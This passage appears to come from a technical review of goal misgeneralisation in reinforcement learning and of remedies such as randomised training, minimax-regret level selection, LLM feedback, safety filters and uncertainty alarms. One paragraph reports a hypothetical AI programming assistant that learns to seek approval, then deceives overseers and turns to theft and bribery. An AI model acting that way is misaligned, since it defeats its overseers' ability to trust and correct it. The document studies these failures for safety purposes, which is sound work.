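Langosco and colleagues argue that the conditions for goal misgeneralisation are easy to meet. Training must be varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in use. They expect almost every complex real-world task to meet both conditions. That seems right, but it shows only that there are many opportunities for goal misgeneralisation. It is still unclear how many of them lead to failures in camera-guided machines, and none of these experiments measures this.

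### Is it a goal or a habit?

Another objection is that researchers infer the "goal" from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. If the cart drives down a red lane, it might be competently avoiding yellow, or it might be trying to avoid hazards and failing to recognise this one. Shah and colleagues' definition covers only behaviour, and they compare their use of "goal" to the intentional stance in philosophy, which means treating something as if it had aims because doing so helps to predict it. Their test of whether a little tuning brings out the intended behaviour could help to separate the two explanations.

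Another possibility is that the agent learned only a habit and has no goal. In CoinRun, moving right was nearly always correct. The agent passed through the permeable wall every time, as we would expect if it had a habit of moving right. The fixed run-and-jump policy in KAGE-Bench shows how well such a habit can work in a platform game.

Langosco and colleagues used the permeable wall to choose between two candidate goals. They say it is enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists, and they don't claim to have found the only goal that fits. They also say their experiments do not show mesa-optimisation, in which a network learns to run its own search for ways to achieve an objective.

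The habit explanation is less convincing for the mazes. An agent that always moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends, but the trained agent reached the corner in mazes it had never seen. No fixed direction would have worked when the target was a line in a random place. A single habit of movement also wouldn't explain the consistent choices that Brown and Young measured, although learned attractions to certain shapes and colours could explain them without any planning.

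For many safety decisions, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. A cart that drives into a red lane incurs the same cost whether it is pursuing the goal "avoid yellow" or has a habit of steering away from yellow. Under either explanation, the cart can incur a low cost in training and a high cost elsewhere, and changing a cost function that is already correct won't help. The cart could also deliver every parcel on time while driving into red lanes, so on-time delivery isn't evidence that it is safe.

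The difference matters more for predicting what a very capable system might do. Both groups warn that an advanced AI system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary programming assistant that learns to get people to approve its code, rather than to write good code, and eventually resorts to theft and bribery, though they call the details of this story quite implausible. Such behaviour would require an agent that plans how to reach its goal and knows a good deal about its overseers, and a CoinRun agent running past a coin is not evidence of either ability.

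A test could show which explanation fits the cart better. Suppose someone lays yellow mats across its usual aisle, and the only other way to the parcels is through a red forklift lane. A cart with only a habit of turning away from yellow might stop or circle in front of the mats. If the cart can plan a route that avoids yellow, it will take the red lane.

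## Can training be changed so that safe behaviour carries over?

If every forklift lane in training is yellow, even a correct cost function can't distinguish the rule "avoid yellow" from the rule "avoid hazard zones". A remedy has to add information the cost function doesn't provide. This could be the designers' knowledge of which image details are irrelevant, training warehouses where the two rules lead to different behaviour, or some experience of the new warehouse before the cart starts work there.

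### Making altered images lead to the same behaviour

If designers know that the background is irrelevant, they can change it in the training frames and require the network to respond as before. DrQ's shifts of a few pixels are a weak version of this idea. A much stronger alteration, random overlay, blends each frame with an unrelated photograph:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × photograph pixel

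*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) used both alterations to train a world-model agent called Dr. G. (The paper carries a 2023 conference copyright, and the methods it compares against date from 2021 or earlier.) Dr. G has the structure of the first Dreamer agent, but its world model doesn't learn by reconstructing frames, which would require it to store clouds, shadows and everything else in the background.

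Instead, the model learns by matching. The algorithm makes a shifted copy and an overlaid copy of each frame in a batch, and the encoder turns both into codes. The code of the shifted copy should resemble the overlaid copy of the same frame more than the overlaid copies of other frames. Training raises this share:

share = e^(similarity to the true match) ÷ sum of e^(similarity) over all the overlaid copies

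If the similarity is 3 for the true match and 1 and 0 for two other frames, the true match's share is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.84. The encoder can raise this share by representing what the two copies have in common, such as the position of a robot's leg, and leaving out the photograph.

Dr. G applies the same test to the world model's predictions. The code it predicts for the next moment has to match the code of the overlaid frame that actually follows. Another network has to infer the action taken between two successive predicted states, so those states have to reflect the effects of actions.

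Ha and colleagues trained Dr. G on plain backgrounds in the DeepMind Control Suite, the simulated robot tasks that Kostrikov and colleagues used for DrQ. They then tested it with moving video behind the robot. On Walker Walk with the most distracting videos, Dr. G got a return of 782, compared with 381 for the next-best method and 1 for the original Dreamer. The paper's headline improvement of 117% averages only the 10 of 12 comparisons that Dr. G won, and including the two losses lowers it to about 94%. Each task had three training runs.

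Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, later ran Dr. G ten times per task under seven kinds of visual change, and its average return was below that of plain DreamerV3. The tasks and changes differed from those in the original study, so this doesn't refute the earlier results. But Dr. G's large advantage over the first Dreamer evidently didn't extend to DreamerV3.

Park and colleagues proposed a method, VIGOR, for a weakness specific to world models. An unfamiliar background leads the encoder to produce a code unlike those from training. The world model then predicts the next code from that one, and each later code from its own previous prediction. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, an initial error of 0.1 would grow to 0.76 after five steps. A policy that acts directly on the encoder's output doesn't compound errors this way.

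The main version of VIGOR extends TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model and doesn't redraw frames. It changes the training in three ways:

1. Half of each batch gets only a small random shift, and the other half gets a shift and an overlay.
2. The world model predicts several steps ahead from both halves. Each prediction has to match the code of the real later frame with only a small shift. A cart's frame blended with a photograph of a beach would therefore have to lead to the same predicted future as an ordinary frame.
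3. The encoder has to give the shifted copy and the overlaid copy of a frame nearly the same code, so that it doesn't drift while the world model learns to ignore the overlay.

All agents trained in clean scenes and encountered the visual changes only in the tests. The table shows average returns in the changed scenes. Robosuite is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. SRM, the strongest competing method, alters training images by masking some spatial frequencies.

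| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| Dr. G | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

VIGOR considerably improved both world-model agents, so the benefit isn't limited to one design. Its lead over SRM is less certain. On Robosuite, the lead was 43.6% by the mean of all results, but only 16.2% by the mean of the middle half, where the two confidence intervals overlap.

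Tests on two tasks from each set suggest that the second change matters most. Without it, VIGOR kept 89% of its return on the Control Suite tasks but only 46% on Robosuite. Without the third change, VIGOR kept 93% and 88% respectively. Overlaying every training frame, instead of leaving half of the batch unaltered, cut the Control Suite return to 48%. Strong alterations can evidently stop a world model from learning properly unless it also has stable targets.

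Even with VIGOR, the average return on the two robot-arm tasks fell from 332 in the easiest changed scenes to 146 in the hardest. Camera rotations also remained difficult, because the method is designed for changes in appearance, not geometry. The warehouse cart with a tilted camera would probably still misjudge its distance from a lane.

Neither study measured safety cost, which a high return can hide.

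The overlay also leaves the yellow paint usable as a clue. Suppose a lane has a yellow value of 0.9, the floor beside it has 0.1, and α is 0.5. Blending in a photograph halves the average difference from 0.8 to 0.4, but the lane is still usually yellower than the floor. Two copies of the frame both show the yellow lane, so the matching test could even encourage the encoder to represent it.

### Repainting some of the lanes

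Designers who suspect that an agent relies on the colour of the paint can vary that colour in the simulator. This method, domain randomisation, draws levels or appearances at random from a fixed, broad distribution. It worked well for backgrounds in KAGE-Bench, where training on three images removed the relative drop in success.

The simple cart shows why. Its braking force is w₁x + w₂z, where x is the closeness of the lane and z is the amount of yellow. With only yellow lanes, training stopped at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6 instead of 1 and 0. If some training lanes are red, z is 0 at those lanes and the cart brakes too weakly, so the update raises w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. The weights then add up to more than 1, so the cart brakes too hard at yellow lanes, and the next update there lowers both. Repeating these updates moves the weights towards 1 and 0.

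In this example, training eventually reaches the right weights with any share of red lanes above zero, but it is slow when red lanes are rare. With 1% red lanes, it takes about ten times as long as with 10%. If training stopped early, the cart would still depend partly on yellow, and its average score would hardly change.

Randomising the paint also requires designers to think of varying it. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty that designers must anticipate every relevant kind of variation before the system is used. Many conditions stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. The cart's designers might vary every colour in the warehouse but never include a lane that moves during the day.

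### How many levels have to separate the goals?

Variety can correct a wrong goal in the same way, as long as some levels reward the intended goal and not the proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained additional CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end, and higher percentages reduced it further.

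They also recorded how often the agent died or got stuck in levels of the training type. This is the closest their CoinRun experiments came to measuring safety, but it counts a fatal collision and a harmless halt as the same kind of failure, so it isn't a separate safety cost.

Shah and colleagues placed the coin away from the end in more of the training levels than Langosco and colleagues did, but over a narrower range. The coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, with equal probability, so it was away from the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. The trained agents collected coins placed anywhere in the level, so the training positions didn't have to cover all the test positions. Shah and colleagues reported only the reward for this experiment.

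Variety also helped with the agent that kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as agents trained on the full 200 steps.

In the mazes, the agent relied on location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large region during training, so the 2% figure for CoinRun is a poor guide to how much variety another task needs.

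It could also mislead designers who train with a cost limit. In CoinRun, an agent that missed the coin lost the whole reward for that level. If 2% of the cart's training warehouses had lanes of another colour, a cart that avoided only yellow lanes would have an average cost of 1.2, far below the limit of 25. The designers would need a much lower limit, or a separate limit for the warehouses with other colours.

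### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

Domain randomisation samples the revealing levels only as often as its fixed distribution contains them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to make them more common during training without knowing the proxy in advance. It selects levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets there:

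regret of π in level θ = best return possible in θ − return of π in θ

Suppose returns are scaled to between 0 and 1, and an "avoid yellow" policy gets the best possible return in 999 warehouses but falls 0.6 short in the one with red lanes. Its average regret, or shortfall, is only 0.0006, so ordinary training may not correct it. An adversary, here a program that chooses training levels, would repeatedly give it the red-lane warehouse. The policy can only reduce its regret there by learning to avoid the red lanes.

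Formally, training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

minimum over π of [ maximum over level distributions Λ of the average regret of π on Λ ]

This is the minimax expected regret objective. By Theorem 2, every policy within ε of the minimum also has an average return within ε of the best possible when it is used on any mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen.

In the basic version, the policy observes exactly which level it is in, so a single policy could act perfectly in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret across levels is also at most ε.

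With ε = 0.01, minimax training would keep the cart's return in use within 0.01 of the best. Under Theorem 1, ordinary training with the same tolerance could leave it more than 0.45 below the best. The minimax objective limits the loss in every level, whereas ordinary training limits only the average loss, which can be small even when the loss in rare levels is large.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return wouldn't work as well. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy gets a return of zero in them. An adversary looking for low returns could fill training with these mazes, where the agent can't learn anything. Regret in these mazes is zero, because no policy could do better.

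The theorem depends on two demanding conditions: the level generator must be able to produce the revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. If the designers' map leaves out the forklift lanes in the red warehouse, an agent that cuts through them still earns the full reward, and the adversary gains nothing by selecting that warehouse. Designers are also most likely to make mistakes in the reward for rare and unusual places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work.

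The guarantee is also weaker when the policy sees only camera images, which can hide part of the state. Suppose two warehouses look the same from a blind corner, but a forklift is coming in only one of them. No policy can both keep its speed in the empty warehouse and slow down in the other, so even the best policy has some regret. The version of the theorem for partly hidden states adds this unavoidable regret to the bound. The bound also loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

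The guarantee applies to return, and only indirectly to safety. If each dangerous step lowers the scaled return by 0.001, a shortfall of 0.01 could come from ten steps in a forklift lane. An adversary that instead selected levels where the policy exceeds its cost limit would fit the cart's problem better, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds, using PPO for every agent. In training, they mixed ordinary levels with levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried zero and 100%. The final tests used only separating levels.

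| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in levels where it differed from the intended goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, the only world where the paper reports trying it.

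Two other methods select levels by regret. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest regret. It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on newly generated levels and training on levels from the store. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

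Both methods require the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers tried computing it exactly with a graph algorithm, which was possible in these small worlds. They also tried a more practical alternative, using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of the regret-based training avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels were separating, and some versions did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds whenever there were any separating levels, even one in 100,000. When there were none, it succeeded only in a further experiment where its edits could create them.

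The practical estimate of regret failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL using it did worse than domain randomisation. The ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely got a high return by chance, so the method underestimated the return that was possible.

Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 1, the current policy gets 0.3, and the agent's best return so far is 0.35. The true regret is 0.7, but the estimate is only 0.05. The method discards the level because the agent has never done well in it, even though the agent needs more practice there. A warehouse with a difficult safe route could cause the same problem. If the cart had never found the route, its low return would look like the best possible.

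The agents in these experiments learned from a 15 by 15 grid with several layers of yes-or-no values marking where the objects were, not from camera images. An agent could therefore distinguish cheese from a dish without learning what either looks like. Minimax regret might work with cameras too, but the agent would have to learn to recognise the relevant objects while the adversary kept changing the levels. The main results measured only return, with no separate safety cost.

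### Using unrewarded experience from the new place

If the designers can't produce the revealing levels in training, the agent may have to get information from the setting where it is used. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the coin problem with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. ACE is meant for concept extrapolation, which means extending what an agent learned in training to situations where the old evidence no longer settles the question.

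The agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. The rest of the procedure used levels with the coin in random places:

1. The agent explored 50 of these levels, mostly by moving right, and stored images from the first 50 steps in each. It received no reward.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched reaching the right-hand end, and the other matched getting the coin.
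3. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right one.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers compared both versions with the original agent and a fixed policy that kept moving right and sometimes jumped, whether or not a coin was in view. Each agent played 50,000 new levels.

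| Agent | Levels in which it took the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy that ignores the coin | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without a human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the policy that ignores the coin by only 3.63 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think it may just have been better at avoiding obstacles. ACE with a human choice beat that policy by 16.20 points, which they describe as more than a fourfold improvement. The share of levels in which the agent failed to take the coin fell less sharply, from about 41% to 28%. In some of those levels, the agent may have died or got stuck rather than pursued the wrong goal.

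The ACE agent did behave differently from the standard agent. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, leaving the coin behind, while the ACE agent went back for it. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two candidates or whether it would find the right ones in a more complicated task.

The paper didn't measure safety cost, and one of its examples suggests why that matters. The standard agent got stuck on the left of a level because there were monsters ahead. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin before the monsters could reach it, which was good play because taking the coin ends the level. A cart that raced past forklifts to deliver a parcel would rely on the same kind of timing to avoid a collision.

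For the cart, the two candidates might be "yellow floor is dangerous" and "forklift lanes are dangerous". A person could tell which is right by looking at two photographs. Without an answer, the cart could avoid both yellow floor and forklift lanes, which would mean a few detours around the canteen. But it would first need images from the new warehouse, and it couldn't safely collect them by driving into red lanes, so someone could push it around or drive it by remote control.

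### Asking a language model to judge the behaviour

A language model can provide judgements when a correct reward isn't available in the new levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this with GPT-4 Turbo in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, on the maze task that Langosco and colleagues had used. They too varied the size of the corner region that held the cheese in training.

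The researchers paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location and suggested moving the cheese around. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts.

GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these attempts and chose the better one in each, working from text versions of the mazes instead of images. It tended to choose whichever attempt came second, so the researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model to predict GPT-4's choices, using the formula that Brown and Young used for choices between objects. An attempt's score is the sum of the rewards that the model gives its steps. For the last third of training, the agent returned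 to the original mazes and learned from this reward model.

The resulting agents had a higher test reward than ordinary agents for seven of the region sizes and about the same for the other three. The improvement was largest for a region of size 4. The method didn't help at size 1, because the cheese was in the same corner in every training maze. Reaching the cheese always meant reaching the corner, so even a reward model that rewarded reaching the cheese couldn't lead to different behaviour.

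GPT-4 was much better at judging the task than at doing it. It correctly recognised whether an attempt had reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, where guessing would give about 50%. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. Later language models would probably do better at both. This result is encouraging for safety systems, because a model doesn't have to be able to do a task in order to judge it.

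The method still needs new scenes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If a simulator can produce those scenes and a correct reward for them, training in them directly is simpler. Nait El Barj and Sautory designed their method for cases where that reward isn't available or the training environment can't be changed.

Their evaluation used only the reward for reaching the cheese. A similar judge could compare the cart's trips for danger, but its judgements would need checking against real violations. For example, the CLIP danger scores in VLM-Safe-RL were lower on average before a collision.

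## Can unfamiliar scenes be caught while the agent is running?

Even if the training warehouses are varied, the cart may end up in one that differs in a way its designers never considered. The designers can add a check that runs alongside the policy. A safety filter replaces actions that it predicts will lead to harm. An unfamiliarity detector raises an alarm when a scene is unlike those in training, and the agent can then stop or ask a person for help. Either check helps only if it works in the scenes where the policy fails.

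### Filters that receive the positions of the hazards

Some filters use a control barrier function h, the classical version of the barrier that Zhan and colleagues' method learned from images. For the cart, h could be the distance in metres to the nearest forklift lane. The filter enforces this condition:

change in h per second ≥ −α × h

With α = 0.5, the cart can approach a lane at 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, 1.5 at 3 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. If the policy commands 2 metres per second when the cart is 3 metres away, the filter lowers the speed to 1.5. It doesn't affect movement parallel to the lane. α has to suit the brakes. At 0.5, the cart never has to slow down by more than 1 metre per second each second, which is the most it can manage.

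Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also used such a filter during training. It corrected each action before the simulator carried it out, and the policy lost reward for needing the correction. When h is a distance, the extra reward is:

r = −x + e^(−x² ÷ σ²) − 1

Here x is the size of the correction, and σ sets how quickly the second part of the penalty grows. A policy that proposes safe actions receives no penalty. For the cart's correction of 0.5, with σ = 0.5, r is about −1.13.

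They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward. The filter had always corrected its mistakes, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid obstacles. Adding the safety reward largely solved this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues prefer to run real robots without a filter because errors in position estimates make one hard to use. Where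 good position estimates are available, their results favour keeping the filter.

They also trained a humanoid robot that avoided obstacles even when its speed command would have taken it into them. A depth camera located the obstacles, and software treated them as cylinders, so the method didn't have to learn from the reward what an obstacle looks like. A filter like this would protect the cart in a warehouse with red lanes if it had a correct map and the cart's position.

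Without a map, the filter has to find the lanes in the images. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a camera-only filter that learns to imitate a filter with access to exact positions. It trains in a realistic simulation of the site where the robot will work. The imitation can succeed only if recent images contain enough information to infer the original filter's decisions.

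### Filters that predict danger from camera images

Some hazards are hard to describe with distances. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It works in the latent space of a world model:

1. The world model learns from recordings how the latent state z changes after each action.
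2. People label the frames that show a failure. A classifier learns a safety margin ℓ(z) from these labels, with negative values for failures.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model finds the safest available behaviour, called the fallback policy, and a value V(z) for each latent state.
4. In use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is high enough there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

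The value satisfies this equation, where z′ is the next latent state:

V(z) = min[ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) ]

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible. Suppose a cart is moving too fast to stop before a lane. Its margin might be 0.6 now but fall to −0.2 even with full braking, so V is already −0.2.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%. Another filter, based on the estimated risk of a violation, achieved 22%, but at that setting it left 70% of attempts unfinished.

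With the real bag, a policy that had learned from unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and four of 15 with it. Three of those four spills each involved a single Skittle.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed an unsafe lifting motion with unfamiliar bags and backgrounds. The filter prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, although it had trained only on red bags and a wooden surface. It failed with two kinds of M&M's. Those bags were stiffer, and the researchers suspect the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

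The success with new colours is only partly reassuring for the cart. Every training bag was red, whether or not it spilled, so the filter couldn't use red to predict a spill. But in the cart's training warehouses, yellow paint predicts the hazard almost perfectly.

### Detecting unreliable predictions

A world model can also be wrong about places missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model had never trained on entries into one of the hazard zones. When the model predicted the result of driving into that zone, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe position. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

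Seo and colleagues trained several small networks, five in their robot tasks, to predict the next latent state. The networks start with different random weights. They tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. The measure of disagreement is:

u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because their predictions match in treating the outcome as random. If each confidently predicts a different outcome, u is high. The filter treats any u above a threshold as a failure, so the fallback policy steers away from known hazards and from situations where predictions are unreliable.

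They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The table gives the results of 1,000 trials for each version.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, with a measure that also reacts to randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

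Adding disagreement to the latent filter reduced failures by a third, but one attempt in five still failed. The modified filter also intervened about five times as often as the ordinary one.

Other detectors use reconstruction error. A network trained to compress and reconstruct its training images often reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error can trigger an alarm.

### Setting a 5% false-alarm threshold

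Seo and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranking of past scores to limit the error rate on new ones. For the block task, they kept 100 runs out of training and followed these steps:

1. They measured disagreement at every step of each run.
2. They gave each run a single score, chosen so that at least 95% of its steps were at or below that value.
3. They sorted the 100 scores and used the 96th smallest as the threshold.

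If a new run comes from the same distribution as these 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5 ÷ 101, or just under 5%.

The 5% limit applies to whole runs. A cart trip of 200 steps could have ten steps above the threshold and still count as normal, so an alarm that sounded at every such step would go off more often than one would expect from the 5% limit.

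The ranking argument fails if the cart moves to a different kind of warehouse, because the new trips no longer come from the same distribution. The alarm might then sound on every trip or on none. Even in familiar warehouses, the 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to the share of dangerous scenes that the detector misses.

Designers can limit missed hazards by calibrating the filter on unsafe actions instead, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does. Suppose the cart's designers have danger scores for 99 unsafe actions that they kept out of training. If the filter refuses any action that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of these, a new hazard of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of getting through. Lowering this to one in 1,000 would take at least 999 unsafe examples. Even then, the calculation wouldn't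 apply to red lanes if all the examples came from yellow ones.

A low disagreement score can be correct and still fail to warn of danger. In a real-world test with the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block. Disagreement stayed below the threshold, and the filter still blocked an unsafe push. Larger visual changes raised disagreement above the threshold, and the robot stopped. The cart's five networks might all correctly predict that it will roll smoothly across a red floor, but their agreement wouldn't show that the failure classifier had mistaken a forklift lane for ordinary floor.

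### Asking for help too late

An agent that detects an unfamiliar situation could ask someone what to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, acted as the mentor. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

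They first tried five signals based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. For example, it could ask for help whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold taken from training. All five signals helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help.

But the agent made most of its requests for help at the wall on the far right, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level, because it had learned to keep moving right and a coin on the way did little to make it uncertain. A cart with the same fault would ask for help only after crossing the red lane.

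Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector to look for unusual observations. Running it on raw images worked only slightly better than the action signals. Running it on the agent's internal features worked better, but no better than asking the mentor for help at random moments. Random requests clearly outperformed the action signals, probably because more of them came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

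To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. The program that used raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that used the agent's features asked more often without a visible coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Both programs did far better than the earlier methods, so those methods did poorly because the agent asked at the wrong times, not because the help was poor.

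The researchers' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They used features from near the end of the network, and asking near ledges worked so well that the second program may have had little need to detect coins. Hilton and colleagues found coin-detecting features in a different CoinRun network. Still, Trinh and colleagues' results show that a detector that relies on the policy's features can miss a misplaced coin.

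The mentor in this experiment was also always available, and the agent's reward included no penalty for asking. In a real warehouse, a person would have to answer before the cart reached the lane.

### When the check makes the same mistake as the policy

Suppose the policy fails to stop at one lane in 100, and a filter misses one dangerous action in 20. If their errors are independent, the cart enters one lane in 2,000. But if both rely on yellow paint to detect lanes, they will fail together in a warehouse with red lanes, and the cart could enter almost every lane. Tests in warehouses with yellow lanes can't rule this out.

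Mootz and colleagues prove a simple version of this limit. If an encoder gives two states the same latent code, any filter that uses only the code and the proposed action must make the same decision about a given action in both states. If that action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them. A second encoder can recover information the first one discarded, but not information that was never in the image.

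They also measure how many safe actions a filter would have to refuse in order to block the dangerous ones. They group similar latent codes and actions into cells, then count the share of safe actions in cells that also contain a dangerous one. If 300 of the cart's 1,000 recorded safe actions are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least 30% of safe actions to block every recorded hazard. In a camera-based navigation task, they compared three filter designs calibrated to the same level of missed hazards. The design with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the fewest refusals, and the robot reached the most goals with it. For the cart, however, an encoder trained on safety labels from yellow lanes could learn to rely on yellow again.

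Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the image lacks information the safety filter needs. A robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only a colour camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan in time in every trial.

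Standard accuracy made the colour camera seem much better than it was. A simple classifier using its images correctly labelled 87% of frames as safe or overheated, but most frames were safe. When safe and overheated frames counted equally, the classifier's accuracy was only 63%.

In another task, the robot poured from an opaque bottle filled with rice. The colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

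### The price of independent sensors and stopping rules

Infrared and touch sensors helped because they measured something the colour camera couldn't. Kim and colleagues also found ways to make robots safer when they had only the colour camera to rely on while running. For the wax, they used infrared images to help train the world model. For the rice, they adjusted the controller's caution according to how well the model predicted failures. Both changes made the robots more conservative.

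For the cart, a laser range sensor could detect forklifts whatever colour the lanes were, and a simple rule could stop the cart when anything came too close. This rule wouldn't depend on the policy's learned features, but it would need a large safety distance. At 2 metres per second, the cart takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. A forklift approaching at 3 metres per second covers another 6 metres in that time, so the cart would have to start braking when the forklift was 8 metres away. The cart might therefore hardly move in a busy warehouse.

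The sensor also wouldn't detect an empty red lane, which has the same shape as any other floor. Detecting one would take a map and a positioning system, and someone would have to survey every new warehouse. The filter would miss any lane the surveyor left off the map.

Alarms also interrupt work. If 20 carts each make 50 trips a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 flagged trips a day, even in familiar warehouses. Someone has to deal with each one, and after enough false alarms may start approving them without looking carefully.

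Seo and colleagues' robot halts and requests human help when even its fallback action leads to high disagreement. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a cart in a forklift lane has to leave the lane before it stops, so it needs a reliable way to tell where the lane ends.
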